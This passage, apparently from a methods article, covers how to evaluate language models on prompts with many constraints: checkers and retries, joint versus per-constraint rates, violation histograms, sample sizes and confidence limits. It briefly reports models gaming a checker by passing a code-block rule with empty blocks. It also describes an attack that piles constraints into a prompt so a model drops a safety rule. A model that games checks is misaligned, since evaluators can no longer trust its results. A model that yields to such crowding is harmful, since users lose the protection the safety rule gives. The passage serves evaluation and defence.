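For a process with a checker and retries, a developer should measure three things after the last permitted attempt: the share of prompts that end with a correct response, the share that end with a flawed response the checker accepted, and the average number of attempts. The even system does better here if the checker is good. Of the three remedies Dong and colleagues tried, generating several responses and rejecting the failures worked best. It raised Qwen3-4B, a small model, above the strongest open model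 in their tests.

MultiCodeIF includes a test in which the model is told which constraint it broke and tries again. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate rose from 63.0% to 83.4% over four rounds of feedback, but the last round added only 1.1 points. The starting rate equals the model's average on single-constraint tasks, so the test probably used those tasks. Responses with several violations may be harder to repair.

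Retries can also pass because of gaps in a checker. In Vasileva's benchmark, 82.4% of the responses that passed the rule requiring code blocks used empty ones. If the same checker guides the retries and scores the result, the success rate rises whether or not the responses become more useful.

When several violations together are dangerous, a developer should set a limit before testing and report how many prompts exceed it. With a limit of four violations, the even system exceeds it on about a thousandth as many prompts. The developer should also report how often particular dangerous combinations occur, such as a wrong figure without a source, because a count of violations doesn't identify them.

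### When some constraints matter more

A weighted average that favors important constraints can't distinguish the two hypothetical systems, because each constraint passes 95% of the time in both, so every weighted average is also 95%. It also lets minor successes offset a serious failure. If a safety rule counts ten times as much as each of nine formatting rules, a response that breaks only the safety rule still scores 47%.

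It is better to report joint success on the critical constraints separately. If two of the ten are critical, the even system passes both on 90.3% of prompts and the clustered system on 92.5%. The difference is about 2 points, compared with 30 when all ten are critical. If only one is critical, the systems are equally good.

Separate results for each constraint also matter because models drop some constraints much more often than others. Vasileva tested this with prompts that no response could satisfy. When a prompt banned a letter but required words containing it, models usually included the words and almost always broke the ban. Vasileva warns that an attacker could add many constraints to a prompt so that a model drops a safety rule. If that rule's pass rate fell from 95% to 45%, the constraint-level rate over ten constraints would fall by only 5 points.

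### A minimum report

A published evaluation should include at least the following:

1. The joint success rate and the constraint-level pass rate for each number of constraints.
2. A histogram of violations per prompt.
3. Both rates for each type of prompt, with the types chosen before testing.
4. Results from repeated runs at the settings used in practice.
5. Intervals calculated by resampling whole prompts.

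The histogram is the most useful addition to the two rates. The table gives the expected histograms for 1,000 prompts with ten constraints each.

| Violations | Even system | Clustered system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 599 | 900 |
| 1 | 315 | 1 |
| 2 | 75 | 4 |
| 3 | 10 | 12 |
| 4 | 1 | 21 |
| 5 or more | 0 | 62 |

If the last row were split into exact counts, a reader could calculate the first five metrics in the comparison table. The reader could also calculate the harm from any use in which harm depends only on the number of violations. The other three metrics can be calculated from results by type of prompt and from repeated runs.

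The report should also explain how it counts missing responses. Vasileva excluded 397 of the 4,527 prompts for Claude 4.7 Opus, mostly because a content filter blocked them. If the excluded prompts were spread evenly over the benchmark, counting them as failures would lower the model's joint success rate from 49.6% to about 45%.

If a language model judges the responses, the report should name it. Xu and colleagues found that changing the judge moved a model's score by 5 to 9 points but barely affected the rankings. The choice of judge therefore matters more to a developer who needs 90% joint success than to one who only wants the better of two models.

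Results by type are easy to misread because the worst of many types scores low partly by chance. Suppose a developer divides 1,000 prompts into ten types of 100 each. The even system is equally good at all ten, but its lowest measured joint success rate would average about 52%, nearly 8 points below its true rate. The developer should test the worst type again on new prompts before concluding that it is harder.

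Five runs of 1,000 prompts require 5,000 responses per model, close to the 4,527 that Vasileva requested from each model in a single run and the 5,410 that IFEval++ requires. Running every prompt once and a random 200 of them four more times would require only 1,800. For the clustered system, this would estimate to within about 4 percentage points the share of prompts that pass all five attempts.

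Rare failures take many more prompts to find. To have a 95% chance of seeing a response with five or more violations, a developer would need 47 prompts for the clustered system and about 47,000 for the even one. Measuring how often such responses occur takes far more prompts than seeing one. If they occur on 1% of prompts, it takes about 1,500 prompts to measure that share to within half a percentage point.

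When a test finds no severe failures, resampling the prompts gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which is far too optimistic. A better 95% upper confidence limit is about 3 divided by the number of prompts. After 1,000 prompts without a severe failure, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 severe failures in a million prompts.
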